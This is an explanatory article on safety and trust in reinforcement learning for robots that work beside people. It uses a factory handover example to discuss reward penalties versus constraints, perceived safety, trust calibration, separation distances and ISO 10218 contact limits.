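# Safety and trust in reinforcement learning for robots that work with people and with other robots

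## How robots learn from reward, and what safety and trust mean

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program improves by trial and error. The program tries actions, receives a numerical score for each result, and changes its behaviour to raise its total score. Unlike a program trained on labelled examples, it is not given the correct action in advance. Roboticists have used the method for walking over rough ground, grasping and assembly. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2025) lists drone controllers that beat human champions at racing among the method's successes.

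Researchers have also applied reinforcement learning to robots that work within reach of people, such as those that hand objects over and take them back. Such a robot can injure a person or frighten them without touching them, and the person may come to rely on it too much or refuse to use it. The reward used in training usually measures none of this. Gu, Kshirsagar and colleagues (2023) observe in *A Human-Centered Safe Robot Reinforcement Learning Framework with Interactive Behaviors* that most reinforcement-learning methods maximise reward without considering safety constraints.

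### A handover at a shared bench

At a workbench in a small factory, for example, a robot arm (the handover arm) picks metal brackets from a tray and passes them to a worker, who bolts them to a frame. A second robot (the sorting robot) refills the tray and reaches through the same space.

A computer reads the situation at the bench ten times a second and each time sends the handover arm a command. The situation is called the *state* and includes the arm's joint angles and speeds, the positions of the bracket and the worker's hands, and the position and speed of the sorting robot's gripper. The command, here a set of joint speeds, is the *action*. The *policy* is the rule, usually a neural network, that maps what the robot observes to an action. After each action, the robot receives a *reward*, a single number that the engineer defined. Suppose the reward is 1 when the worker takes the bracket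 and 0 at every other moment. An *episode* is one attempt at a handover, which ends when the worker has the bracket or when twenty seconds have passed.

The standard mathematical description of such a problem is the *Markov decision process*. *Reinforcement Learning Approaches in Social Robotics* (Akalin and Loutfi, 2021) defines it by five elements: the possible states, the possible actions, the probability of moving from one state to another given an action, the reward function, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the state must contain everything about the past that affects the future. If the worker flinched a minute ago and will therefore pull back early this time, a state that includes only present positions does not meet this condition.

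Training adjusts the policy π to make the expected return as large as possible:

$$ J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\bigl[\, r(s_0,a_0) + \gamma\, r(s_1,a_1) + \gamma^{2} r(s_2,a_2) + \dots + \gamma^{T} r(s_T,a_T) \,\bigr] $$

Here r(s_t, a_t) is the reward for taking action a_t in state s_t at step t, and T is the last step of the episode. The sum is the *return*. 𝔼 is the average over all the episodes the policy would produce, which vary because brackets lie differently in the tray and workers move differently. The factor γ^t shrinks later rewards, which is called *discounting*. With γ = 0.99 and ten steps a second, a handover after four seconds has a return of 0.99^40, or about 0.67, and a handover after six seconds has a return of about 0.55. Training will therefore favour faster handovers, even though the engineer never asked for speed.

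The return includes only what the engineer wrote into r. Delivering the bracket in four seconds yields a return of 0.67 whether the bracket passes a few centimetres from the worker's face or takes a wide detour. Rare events also have little effect on the average. Suppose a fast policy delivers the bracket in four seconds in 999 episodes out of 1,000, and in the remaining episode strikes the worker's wrist and drops it. Its expected return is still about 0.668, well above the 0.55 of a slower policy that never touches anybody. Engineers can subtract a penalty for the blow, and *A survey on deep reinforcement learning for human-robot interaction* (2026) reports that rewards in this field typically do include penalties for excessive force and unsafe configurations. But the penalty is part of the same sum as the reward for speed, so gains in speed can offset it.

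### Training in simulation

Early in training, a policy is close to random. Gu and colleagues point out that in model-free reinforcement learning, where the robot has no built-in model of how the world responds, it cannot avoid a destructive action unless it has already tried that action or a similar one. No factory can allow such attempts when they could injure a worker. Akalin and Loutfi add that long training sessions bore and tire users and wear out the hardware. Engineers therefore do most of the training in simulation, where a collision harms no one and breaks nothing, and where training can run faster than real time. Modern simulators run thousands of robots at once on graphics processors.

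A simulator only approximates the real world, and Aljalbout and colleagues call the mismatch the *reality gap*. They distinguish it from the *performance gap*, the difference between a policy's expected return in simulation and on the real robot. On a real robot, joints flex, friction changes, and battery voltage drops under load. Simulators are particularly weak at modeling contact, which they commonly reduce to points and springs.

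In a simulated handover, though, the worker is probably the least accurately modelled part. Simulated people are usually simplified agents with predefined movements and a few basic reactions, and a policy can exploit errors in that behaviour. If the simulated worker always holds out a still, open palm, the arm may learn to drive the bracket at full speed to where the palm should be. A common remedy is to vary the simulator at random during training, so that the policy has to succeed under many conditions. The right range of variation is less obvious for human behaviour than for friction, and Akalin and Loutfi note that a realistic simulated human requires a predictive model of interactive behaviour and of social norms.

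Workers change their behavior as they use a robot. A Markov decision process assumes fixed transition probabilities, but a worker who has learned a robot arm's timing begins to reach earlier, so the probabilities no longer match those the arm trained on. *A survey on deep reinforcement learning for human-robot interaction* describes this as a violation of the assumption caused by the success of the learning itself, since person and robot adapt to each other.

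### What the sensors do not show

So far we have assumed that the policy receives the full state. On a real bench, it receives only camera images and joint readings, which leave out much of what matters, such as whether the worker is ready for the bracket or thinking about the last bolt.

The *partially observable* Markov decision process covers this case. It adds a set of possible observations and a sensor model that links each state to sensor readings. In Aljalbout and colleagues' version, the robot maintains a *belief*, a probability distribution over states that it updates from past observations and actions, and the policy maps this belief to an action. In practice, engineers often replace this distribution with a compact set of features computed from the raw sensor data.

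The arm can use Bayes' rule to update its belief that the worker is ready. Suppose it starts with a probability of 0.5, and the worker's hand then moves towards the gripper. If ready workers make this movement 80% of the time and unready ones 20% of the time, the new probability is 0.5 × 0.8 / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8. Another independent sign of the same strength raises it to about 0.94, at which point the arm might reasonably extend.

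Like the worker's readiness, the worker's trust in the arm is hidden from cameras, but behaviour gives evidence of it. A worker who reaches in early probably trusts the arm more than one who waits for a full stop and keeps a hand near the emergency button. Models that estimate trust treat it as another unobserved part of the state.

### Physical safety and perceived safety

Physical safety concerns harm to the body, and instruments can measure it. *Integrating Perceptions* (Pandey, Parasuraman and Doshi, 2025) calls it absolute physical safety and defines it through quantities such as the distance, velocity and orientation of people relative to the robot. Linard's lecture slides, *Reinforcement Learning and Human-Robot Interaction*, further distinguish two kinds of safety. *Normative safety* means following standards and good practice, for example keeping contact below a numerical limit for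 each part of the body. *Objective safety* is the record in real use, such as injuries per 100,000 handovers. Engineers comply with standards to improve that record, but this may not work.

Perceived safety is how safe a person feels near the robot. Terminology varies, and the survey *Perceived Safety in Physical Human Robot Interaction* (2021) finds that researchers use psychological safety, trust, comfort, stress, fear and anxiety to express related concepts. They measure perceived safety with questionnaires, physiological signals, observations of behaviour, and input devices that let people report directly how safe they feel.

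Pandey and colleagues tried to put measured distance and personal feeling into one formula. For a person and a robot that are closing on each other, their index is

$$ I = \left(\frac{d - b - n}{f - n}\right)^{\rho}, \qquad b = \frac{v^2}{2a} $$

where d is the distance between them, v the speed at which it shrinks and a the robot's strongest braking, so that b is the stopping distance. The near limit n is the smallest allowable distance and the far limit f a comfortable one, for instance 0.46 m and 3.7 m. The index runs from 0 (unsafe) to 1 (safe), and anything beyond either end counts as that end. The exponent ρ carries the person. At 2 m, with a closing speed of 0.75 m/s and an assumed braking limit of 1 m/s², the index is 0.39 for ρ = 1. For a nervous person with ρ = 2 the same motion scores 0.15, and for a relaxed one with ρ = 0.5 it scores 0.62.

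They fitted ρ to the answers of 61 people in a mock medical evacuation. Thirty stood by as a wheeled robot passed, and the robot carried the other 31 as casualties. The answers fell into a few user types, which suggests that a robot might not need a separate model for each person. Those playing casualties felt less safe with repeated exposure, although the researchers had expected people to feel safer.

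### Trust, reliance, and trust between robots

Feeling safe beside a machine is different from expecting it to do its job. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as a person's attitude that an agent will help them achieve their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. This is the definition used most in work on automation. The worker at the bench is vulnerable because their fingers are within the gripper's reach, and the outcome is uncertain because they cannot know whether the gripper will let go in time.

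Trust in this sense is an attitude, while *reliance* is a behaviour. Lee and See describe a chain from beliefs to attitudes to intentions to behaviour, with other influences along the way. Operators may trust a machine and intend to use it but lack the time to engage it. A worker with a quota may also take brackets all day from an arm they distrust because it is their only source. Counting accepted handovers therefore measures reliance, and trust only indirectly. Questionnaires measure reported trust, but people who report complete trust in a system do not always act on it.

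Another influential definition, by Mayer, Davis and Schoorman in 1995, treats trust as an intention, the willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions. *Trust Us* reconciles the two definitions by proposing that people form this intention by weighing their attitude against the risk they perceive. A worker could therefore accept a plastic clip from the arm but refuse a blade, even if their attitude to the arm stayed the same.

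Trust is *calibrated* when it matches what the machine can do. Overtrust exceeds the machine's capability and leads to misuse, while distrust falls short of it and leads to disuse. Calibration can differ from one function to another. *ExpressMM* (2026) found that participants in a live demonstration of an expressive mobile robot felt comfortable and safe but had reservations about trusting the robot to hold objects safely. They saw it as useful but gave mixed answers on whether they would rely on it themselves.

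Between the two robots at the bench, trust has a narrower meaning: it is a judgement of reliability and involves no attitude. The sorting robot transmits a message that its gripper will stay clear of the tray for the next three seconds. The handover arm needs to estimate how likely it is that the message is true and that the sorting robot's movements will match it. If 198 of the last 200 such messages proved correct, the estimate might be 0.99, and the arm enters the tray area only when the estimate exceeds a threshold. A delayed network packet, a faulty sensor or a software update that changed the timing can make the message false.

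The research literature also uses "trust" for this. In *Computational models of artificial and natural trust in robotics*, Vinanzi, Romeo and colleagues (2026) reviewed 101 papers and used *artificial trust* to mean a robot's assessment of whether another agent is dependable. The other agent may be a person. For example, a robot that helps to set a table might learn that its partner often drops dishes, and offer to carry them while the partner fetches cutlery. They reserve *natural trust* for a robot's estimate of how much another agent trusts it. If that agent is the worker at the bench, the robot is estimating a human attitude.

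### Frightening, overtrusted and unused robots

People can feel uneasy around a robot that cannot hurt them. *Perceived Safety of Workers in Encounters with Large Industrial AGVs* (2026) compared encounters with a real automated factory vehicle and with a virtual copy seen through a headset. Participants felt slightly less safe near the virtual copy, even though it could not hit them, but with ten participants the result is only indicative. In *Perceived Safety Assessment of Interactive Motions in Human–Soft Robot Interaction*, people rated 15 motions of a soft robotic hand near or against the forearm, and they felt less safe as the hand moved faster.

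Slowing a robot down does not reliably make people feel safer. *Perceived safety in human–cobot interaction* (Tusseyeva, Oleinikov and colleagues, 2022) tested four arm controllers on 48 people. All four used speed and separation monitoring, in which the robot stops before a person can reach it. Participants felt safer when the arm kept to a fixed path than when it replanned continuously, at least with the controllers that ignored heart rate. Reducing speed in response to heart rate lowered productivity and did not make people feel safer. In *Safe, Fluent and Acceptable Motion Generation and Execution for Human–Robot Interaction* (2026), participants also found a robot more hesitant, weaker and rougher when it slowed down while avoiding a person.

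People also follow machines they have reason to distrust. In *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios*, Robinette, Li and colleagues (2016) staged an emergency with artificial smoke and fire alarms. All 26 participants followed a robot's directions, although half had watched the same robot guide people badly a few minutes earlier. The experiment measured reliance rather than trust, and some participants may have followed the robot because they had no better plan. Such reliance can still have severe consequences. Lee and See describe how the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to intervene when its automated navigation malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground.

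Disuse attracts less attention because it leaves no visible damage. In paper mills, some operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit the equipment could have brought. At the bench, the arm might make one abrupt but harmless swing, and the worker might then press the stop button and fetch brackets by hand for the rest of the shift. No injury would be recorded, but the arm would deliver nothing. No training episode would have ended this way unless the simulated worker had a stop button.

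## Why the usual objective leaves safety and trust out

Engineers write some safety into their rewards, at least for robots that drive among pedestrians. *Socially aware navigation for mobile robots* (2025), a survey of deep reinforcement learning for this task, finds penalties for collisions and for coming uncomfortably close in every work it covers. This finding can't be generalized to all robots, because the survey treats these penalties as part of what makes navigation socially aware. For robots in physical contact with people, *A survey on deep reinforcement learning for human-robot interaction* describes penalties on force as typical but gives no figure. Gu and colleagues say that most methods ignore safety constraints, also without giving a figure. Both descriptions can be true, because a penalty in the reward is not a constraint.

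There is less evidence on trust. *A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Coroiu, Vogt and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 20 studies in which people's feedback helped to train a robot. Only one measured trust, and only one measured perceived safety. What researchers measured may differ from what they put in the reward. *Trust and Trustworthiness from Human-Centered Perspective in HRI* (2025) also sorts studies by research theme. None of these surveys counts the reward functions that include a term for injury or trust, so they cannot show how common the omission is, though its causes are easier to establish.

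### Rare harm in an average

Suppose the handover arm can move a bracket fast or slowly. The fast motion earns 10 but causes a harmful contact once in 1,000 episodes, while the slow motion earns 8 and causes none. If the engineer subtracts a penalty P for each harmful contact, the expected return of the fast motion is 10 − P/1,000, which falls below 8 only when P exceeds 2,000. Even with a penalty of 1,000, a hundred times the reward for a fast delivery, the fast motion still has the higher expected return, 9 compared with 8.

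Setting P to 3,000 lowers the fast motion's value to 7, which makes the slow motion the better choice. But the training algorithm has to estimate that value from episodes, and the penalty appears in only about one in 1,000 of them. A batch of 100 fast episodes has a 90% chance of containing no harmful contact, in which case the average return is 10. One contact in the batch lowers the average to −20. The returns vary so much that the algorithm needs about 36,000 fast episodes to reduce the standard error to 0.5, half the difference in expected return between the two motions. A simulator with thousands of robots can supply these quickly. A real arm that takes twenty seconds per handover would need 200 hours and would cause about 36 harmful contacts.

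Averages also hide how harm is spread across episodes. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Mestres, Gabbita et al., 2026) points out that limiting the expected total cost is not equivalent to limiting the probability of a collision. Suppose that under one policy a robot brushes the worker for one time step in each of 10 handovers out of 1,000, and under another it presses against the worker for 10 time steps in one handover out of 1,000. Both policies average 0.01 time steps of contact per handover. The chance of any contact in a handover is 1% under the first policy and 0.1% under the second, though the second may well injure the worker more seriously.

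### The price of a collision

A penalty for injury determines how much task success can offset an injury, and the engineer has to choose it before training. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, argue that a penalty coefficient has no meaning on its own, because its effect depends on the size of the other terms in the sum. Ishihara, Takasugi and colleagues (2025), in *Constraints as Rewards*, note that no systematic procedure exists for choosing the weights in a robot's reward. They suspect that many published successes depended on a lot of trial and error that the papers do not describe.

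Published rewards vary widely in how they weigh collisions against reaching the goal. In *End-to-End Safe Social Navigation via Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Perception* (2026), the penalty is 0.5 for hitting a person and 0.05 for hitting an obstacle, and the reward for reaching the goal is 1. In *A New Trajectory-Oriented Approach to Enhancing Comprehensive Crowd Navigation Performance* (2025), the penalty for a collision is 0.25 and the reward for reaching the goal is also 1. *Learning Social Robot Navigation By Sensing Human Legs* (2026) distinguishes active from passive collisions with pedestrians and penalizes a passive collision less than running out of time, on the grounds that the robot is not entirely responsible for it. The researchers chose the values in preliminary runs to balance the size of the terms. This is a sensible way to make training work, but it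 does not involve deciding how much worse an injury is than a late arrival.

The relative sizes of the rewards and penalties imply how much collision risk is accepted. In *OpenSocInt* (2026), a training environment for robots that move among people, a collision loses 500 points and ends the episode, reaching the goal earns 500, and each step subtracts 5. Ignoring discounting and the terms for heading and social distance, a robot that reaches the goal by a detour of ten extra steps finishes with 50 points less than one that reaches it directly. If the direct route has a collision probability p, its expected return falls by 1,000p, because a collision replaces a gain of 500 with a loss of 500. The direct route therefore has the higher expected return whenever p is below 5%. The social-distance term would lower that threshold near people, but the designers would still have to calculate it to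 know what risk they had accepted.

Ramirez and colleagues also object that a penalty makes it easy to relax a safety requirement without anyone noticing. In the bracket example, halving the penalty doubles the probability of harm up to which the fast motion still has the higher expected return. A team might halve it because training had stalled, and the change would look like routine tuning.

### A penalty of 200 against a reward of 50

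In *Towards Adaptive Interaction Strategies for Human Companion Robot via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Vu and Liu (2026) built a wheeled robot that accompanies a walking person. Thirty times a second, its policy chooses a position in front of, beside or behind the person. The reward includes a bonus of 50 for staying close to the person and a penalty of 200 for a collision, defined as coming closer to an obstacle than a safety threshold. They conclude from these two numbers that the policy "strictly prioritizes safety over all other criteria".

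The comparison holds within a single step, since a step inside the safety threshold scores at most 50 − 200 = −150 and a safe step near the person scores 50. But training maximises the sum over many steps, and the robot receives 50 points at every step on which it is in range, or 1,500 points per second at 30 steps a second. The 200-point penalty for one unsafe step therefore equals the reward for four steps of tracking, which take 0.13 seconds.

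Now suppose the robot has fallen behind and can get back into range sooner by cutting close to an obstacle. Out of range, it earns points in proportion to the distance it closes, and these add up to the same total on either route. If the shortcut includes m unsafe steps and brings k extra steps in range, it pays when

$$ 50k > 200m, \qquad \text{that is,} \qquad k > 4m. $$

Spending half a second, or 15 steps, inside the threshold reduces the score by 3,000 points. The shortcut still raises the total score if it gives the robot more than two extra seconds beside the person. This calculation leaves out discounting and a small penalty for abrupt changes of position. A discount factor of 0.99 would barely change the result for short delays.

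It also assumes that the episode continues after a collision. Vu and Liu do not state whether it does. If a collision ends the episode, the robot also forfeits the tracking reward it would have collected afterwards. With ten seconds left, that reward is 15,000 points. A shortcut that brings one extra second in range, worth 1,500, then pays if

$$ (1-p)(15{,}000 + 1{,}500) - 200p > 15{,}000, $$

which holds for any collision probability p below about 9%. Nearly all of the deterrent now comes from the forfeited tracking reward, and the penalty of 200 adds very little. Safety does not take strict priority in either case.

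This finding concerns only the reward, and other parts of the system handle safety. The system discards positions that conflict with obstacles before the policy chooses. A separate safety filter, which sits between the policy and the motors and changes or blocks unsafe actions, keeps the robot out of the person's intimate zone. The robot succeeded in 86% of 50 simulated trials. The other 14% combines collisions with cases where the robot lost the person, so it does not measure harm. Vu and Liu attribute some of these failures to the robot's caution, which made it stop among obstacles or take a long detour.

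### When a large penalty is enough

Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021) made a serious case for penalties in *Safe Value Functions*. They proved that for a broad class of problems, some finite penalty makes the best policy safe, and that this policy performs the task as well as any safe policy can. Any larger penalty has the same effect, so an engineer who cannot calculate the minimum can choose a large one.

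Their proof assumes that the robot's actions fully determine what happens next, that the robot starts in a state from which it can avoid failure forever, and that once failure becomes unavoidable it occurs within T steps. Under these conditions a dangerous choice always leads to the penalty, so a low probability of failure never reduces the expected penalty. Discounting still shrinks a penalty that arrives late, so the required penalty grows roughly in proportion to 1/γ^T. If a collision becomes unavoidable 50 steps before impact, this factor is 1.65 for γ = 0.99 and 194 for γ = 0.9.

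*Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (2022) reaches a similar guarantee with a harsher rule. Once the simulated robot enters an unsafe state, it stays there and receives the penalty at every later step, so no reward collected beforehand can make up for it. The companion robot, by contrast, is penalized only for the steps it spends too close to an obstacle.

Penalties have also done well in practice. Massiani and colleagues cite a benchmark on Safety Gym, a suite of simulated tasks with hazards, in which penalty methods met the safety limits and outperformed an algorithm designed for constraints. Ending the episode at every collision, however, can stop a robot from learning its task. *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation* (2026) trained a simulated arm to reach a goal among pillars. In preliminary runs, each collision ended the episode,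 and a policy trained without an extra reward term for avoiding obstacles got worse until it collided every time. An episode that ends at the first pillar gives the robot little experience of reaching the goal, so for the main comparison the researchers let the arm pass through pillars with a penalty of 0.2 per step.

Near people, however, some chance of harm usually remains whatever the robot does. Suppose the slow motion also causes a harmful contact, but only once in 10,000 episodes. The slow motion is now the best policy for penalties between about 2,200 and 80,000. Above 80,000 its expected return is negative, and the best policy is to leave the arm still, which is safe but delivers no brackets and earns nothing.

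A penalty also works poorly when the factory accepts a small, stated risk. Suppose, with the original numbers, that the limit is one harmful contact in 2,000 handovers. The best policy within that limit uses the fast motion half the time, for an average reward of 9. No penalty reliably produces this policy. With a penalty below 2,000, the best policy always uses the fast motion and breaks the limit, and with a penalty above 2,000, it always uses the slow one. At exactly 2,000, every mixture has the same return, so maximizing return does not single out the right one. Massiani and colleagues demonstrate the same problem with a two-action example and conclude that penalties alone are ill-suited to tasks that allow some risk.

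Very large penalties can also interfere with training. *Sim-to-Real Transfer for Mobile Robots with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) warns that they may limit exploration, and Massiani and colleagues acknowledge the same difficulty. A policy that receives a huge penalty early in training may stop approaching people, even when it should hand over the bracket.

Ramirez and colleagues argue for explicit limits only when a requirement is non-negotiable, and someone must be able to state that requirement as a threshold on a measurable quantity. They accept penalties for softer preferences, such as smooth motion. They also concede that a policy that meets a limit on its training data may break it on new data. With a limit, the training algorithm can adjust the weight on safety automatically, for example through Lagrange multipliers, but it still needs a record of each harmful event.

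### What simulators and benchmarks record

In simulation, that record includes only what the simulated person is modelled to experience. A simulator can record that the gripper touched a worker's wrist, but not that the worker was startled, unless somebody has modelled that reaction. Engineers therefore often use distance as a proxy for comfort. *End-to-End Safe Social Navigation via Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Perception* and *A New Trajectory-Oriented Approach to Enhancing Comprehensive Crowd Navigation Performance* both penalise the robot when it comes within 0.2 m of a person, regardless of how familiar that person is with the robot.

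*Socially aware navigation for mobile robots* shows the extent of this substitution. Its tables for two families of algorithms list 43 systems and mark every one as addressing comfort, which the survey defines as people's perception of safety and ease. For 28 of them, the tables list only tests in simulation, so those tests involved no physical encounter in which a person could feel safe or unsafe.

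Benchmarks encourage researchers to concentrate on the task. *Support-Constrained RL Enables Real-World Policy Improvement without Real-World Experience* (2026) uses the same success condition for the task reward and for evaluation. Lifting a bottle to 25 cm earns a reward of 10, and the only terms common to all tasks are light penalties on joint speed and abrupt actions. This is reasonable for a robot that works alone, but it can be dangerous when a person is within reach. In *ContactRL* (2025), an arm trained only to reach its target exceeded a contact limit of 50 newtons in 52% of runs.

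Even a score that counts collisions can miss differences in safety. Crowd-navigation studies commonly define success as reaching the goal without a collision, so a robot that misses a child by a centimetre is counted as just as successful as one that waits for the child to pass. *Safe Learning for Contact-Rich Robot Tasks* (Zhang, Dai and colleagues, 2025), which covers tasks with sustained contact such as assembly and massage, found that earlier reviews of reinforcement learning in assembly had concentrated on task success and on how little data training needs. It calls for standard measures of force and safety violations, and for more data on failures and near misses. Without such measures, a team that makes its robot gentler but slightly slower may drop in the rankings.

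### Trust lasts longer than an episode

Trust is harder to put into a reward than force because no sensor measures it. It also depends on more than the robot's behaviour. *Implementation of Human-AI Interaction in Reinforcement Learning* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists among its causes the machine's accuracy and consistency, the person's general tendency to trust technology, and the stakes of the situation. Two workers can therefore trust a robot to different degrees after the same handover.

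One remedy is to ask people as they work, but their answers depend on when they are asked. Coroiu and colleagues tested this with a related quantity, perceived safety. In virtual reality, 44 people sorted crates beside a humanoid robot and rated whether it kept sufficient distance. One group received a prompt after every third crate, while the other opened the rating panel whenever they wished. Prompted participants gave about nine ratings each, 93% of them positive, while the others gave about five each, 78% of them positive. Yet the voluntary ratings matched people's answers to a later questionnaire on perceived safety far better than the prompted ones did.

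Coroiu and colleagues suggest that people judged the last few moments when prompted, although earlier intrusions had shaped their overall impression. The study's design may also have contributed, because the prompt came as a task ended and the robot always stopped before a collision, so its distance was in a sense always sufficient. In either case, a robot trained on the prompted ratings would have received almost constant approval, whatever people thought of it afterwards.

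Trust can also take many handovers to build, while an episode at the bench lasts at most twenty seconds. With γ = 0.99 and ten steps a second, a consequence one minute later counts for 0.24% of its value, and anything after the episode ends is not counted at all. If a jerky handover today leads the worker to fetch brackets by hand tomorrow, neither day's return connects the two events. Engineers could extend the episode to an eight-hour shift and discount less, but the training algorithm would then have to identify which of 288,000 actions had reduced the worker's trust.

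## Setting the limits the robot must respect

An engineer has to translate the instruction "do not hurt anyone" into quantities that the robot can measure or calculate, such as distance, speed, force and energy, and set a limit on each. For the handover arm, the main source of these limits is ISO 10218, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) safety standard for industrial robots. Part 1 covers the robot itself, and Part 2 covers the complete installation. The current edition of both parts dates from 2025, with Part 2 published in February (ISO, 2025). According to The Robot Report, the revision absorbed ISO/TS 15066, previously a separate document on robots that share a workspace with people. ISO still lists the older document as a complement. Engineers who find a contact limit from ISO/TS 15066 in an older paper should check it against the 2025 text.

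The standard covers a fixed arm in a factory. It excludes healthcare, robots that serve the public, and robots that lift or carry people. It also excludes the hazards created when an arm travels on a mobile platform. If the factory put the sorting robot on a wheeled base, the engineer would need another standard for the base's movement.

### Stopping before a person arrives

In speed and separation monitoring, the robot stops before a person can reach it. *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (Thumm, Balletshofer and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual industrial version, a light curtain around the workspace that stops the robot when someone crosses it. At the bench, a curtain would stop the arm at every handover. If a sensor tracks the worker continuously, the arm can keep moving until the worker is too close for the arm's current speed.

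To calculate that distance, suppose the worker walks straight towards the arm at v_h = 1.6 m/s, a limit that Thumm and colleagues give for human movement. The arm moves towards the worker at speed v, takes a time t_r to react, and then brakes at a rate a. It comes to rest after t_r + v/a seconds, so the two must start at least this far apart:

$$ S = v_h\left(t_r + \frac{v}{a}\right) + v\,t_r + \frac{v^2}{2a} $$

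The first term is the distance the worker covers, and the other two are the distance the arm covers while reacting and braking. With a reaction time of 0.1 s and braking at 2.5 m/s², the results are:

| Arm speed | Time to stop | Worker covers | Arm covers | Distance needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 m/s | 0.5 s | 0.80 m | 0.30 m | 1.10 m |
| 0.5 m/s | 0.3 s | 0.48 m | 0.10 m | 0.58 m |
| 0.25 m/s | 0.2 s | 0.32 m | 0.04 m | 0.36 m |

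Halving the speed from 1 m/s nearly halves the distance, mostly because the worker has less time to walk.

These figures assume perfect sensing. If the camera can misplace the worker by 5 cm and its images arrive 0.05 s late, the worker may be 13 cm closer than they appear, so the 1.1 m becomes 1.23 m.

The same equation gives the highest speed allowed at a given distance. When the worker's hand is 0.4 m away, the arm may move at 0.3 m/s. The arm may not move when the hand is within 0.16 m, the distance a hand covers during the reaction time, so the worker can take a bracket only from a stationary arm. Thumm and colleagues describe more elaborate versions that compute every position the robot and the person could reach in the next moments. These let a robot keep working while a person is about 0.2 m away.

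All of this depends on the assumed human speed. If a hand moves toward the arm at 2 m/s, the distance needed is 1.3 m. An arm that began to react at 1.1 m would still be moving at about 0.24 m/s when the hand reached it.

### Limiting the harm from contact

Power and force limiting lets the moving arm touch a person as long as force, pressure or energy stays below a limit for the body part touched. The harm depends greatly on whether the person can move away. Contact is *constrained*, or clamping, when the gripper presses the worker's wrist against the edge of the tray, and *unconstrained* when it bumps a forearm in open space that can give way. Thumm and colleagues cite a study in which unconstrained contact caused critical skin injuries only at impact speeds 5 to 20 times higher than clamping did. Kinetic energy grows with the square of speed, so for the same moving mass this is 25 to 400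 times the energy.

The danger also depends on how long contact lasts. During the first 0.5 s, the *transient* phase, the main danger is the peak force of the impact. In the *quasi-static* phase that follows, the main danger is sustained pressure, which has to stay below the level at which pain begins. A clamped wrist goes through both phases, but the second is negligible for a forearm that can move freely.

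Stopping the motors on contact mainly reduces the squeezing force that follows the initial impact. A robot can detect contact from changes in its motor currents, but in experiments that Thumm and colleagues cite, this was too slow to reduce the initial peak force much. The arm therefore has to be moving slowly enough before it touches anyone.

Thumm and colleagues combine the avoidance of contact with a limit on its energy. For every robot link i, every human body part j and every moment t, they require

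$$ \mathcal{O}^{h}_{j}(t)\cap\mathcal{O}^{r}_{i}(t)=\varnothing \quad\text{or}\quad T_i(t)\le T_{i,j} $$

The two sets on the left contain all the points that the body part and the link could occupy at that moment. If they do not overlap, contact is impossible and the arm may move quickly. If they overlap, the kinetic energy T_i that the link could bring into the contact must not exceed T_{i,j}, the level below which a link of that shape is unlikely to injure that body part. A safety filter can check this condition before each movement. The robot must also locate the worker's head and hands, or it has to apply the strictest limit everywhere.

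The simplest method in ISO 10218 assumes that the mass involved in a contact is half the robot's total mass, whatever the arm's pose. For a 20 kg arm moving at 0.25 m/s, this gives an energy of ½ × 10 × 0.25² = 0.31 J. Thumm and colleagues cite work by Kirschner and colleagues showing that this estimate is incorrect and that engineers should use the *reflected mass*, which is the mass a person would feel at the point and in the direction of contact, and which changes as the arm bends and stretches. At the same speed, a reflected mass of 4 kg gives only 0.13 J, so the arm is moving more slowly than it needs to, while a reflected mass of 16 kg gives 0.5 J, so the standard's method understates the danger.

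A second rule treats any contact as safe while the robot moves at less than 0.25 m/s. Thumm and colleagues argue that heavy robots exceed the force limits even at this speed. At the same speed, a reflected mass of 100 kg carries ten times the energy of 10 kg, so the heavier robot would have to slow from 0.25 m/s to about 0.08 m/s to bring its energy down to that of the lighter one. The rule also permits only blunt shapes, but the handover arm carries metal brackets with corners. In a laboratory study of clamping with sharp and edged shapes, the ISO limits were too high to prevent skin damage. The engineer should therefore test the bracket as well as the gripper, or have the arm hold the bracket with its corners facing away from the worker.

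Thumm and colleagues make these criticisms to support their own alternative. The criticisms address the final draft from 2024, so an engineer should check them against the published wording. Thumm and colleagues also report that experiments seem to confirm the limits for clamping by blunt objects, though results vary widely between studies.

### Robots that fall when they lose power

These limits assume that a robot becomes harmless when it stops. An engineer can usually make a fixed arm safe by cutting its power, but a humanoid robot needs power to stay upright. Machine Design's *Beyond the Collision* warns that cutting power to a 150-pound (68 kg) humanoid could cause a fall more dangerous than the hazard that prompted the stop. If the robot's centre of mass drops by 0.8 m, the fall releases about 530 J, compared with the 5 J carried by an arm with a reflected mass of 10 kg moving at 1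 m/s.

Agility Robotics' *Built for the Real World* describes how the company ran into this problem with Digit, its two-legged warehouse robot. Engineers had added an external safety controller, but Digit fell when it lost communication with the controller. They then put a safety computer on board and added a *category 1 stop*. Automation World's *Agility Robotics' Digit Shows Promise in Line-Side Operations* (2025) explains that this kind of stop keeps the motors powered while the machine slows down and cuts the power only afterwards. Even with these changes, the company kept its deployed robots behind barriers.

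Agility designed the next version, Digit 5, to work without barriers. Tangermann (2026), in *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear*, reports that it moves aside, stops or sits down when its sensors detect a person. These are the company's descriptions, not test results. If sitting down takes two seconds, a person approaching at 1.6 m/s covers 3.2 m before the robot is stable, so the robot has to detect people from much farther away than the handover arm does.

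### Standards and laws for humanoids

No published ISO standard covers balancing robots in factories. BSI, the British standards body, has published a proposal for one. According to the proposal, ISO 10218 does not address the risks of mobility, the standard for driverless trucks excludes balancing robots, and ISO 13482, which covers service robots, does not apply to industrial sites.

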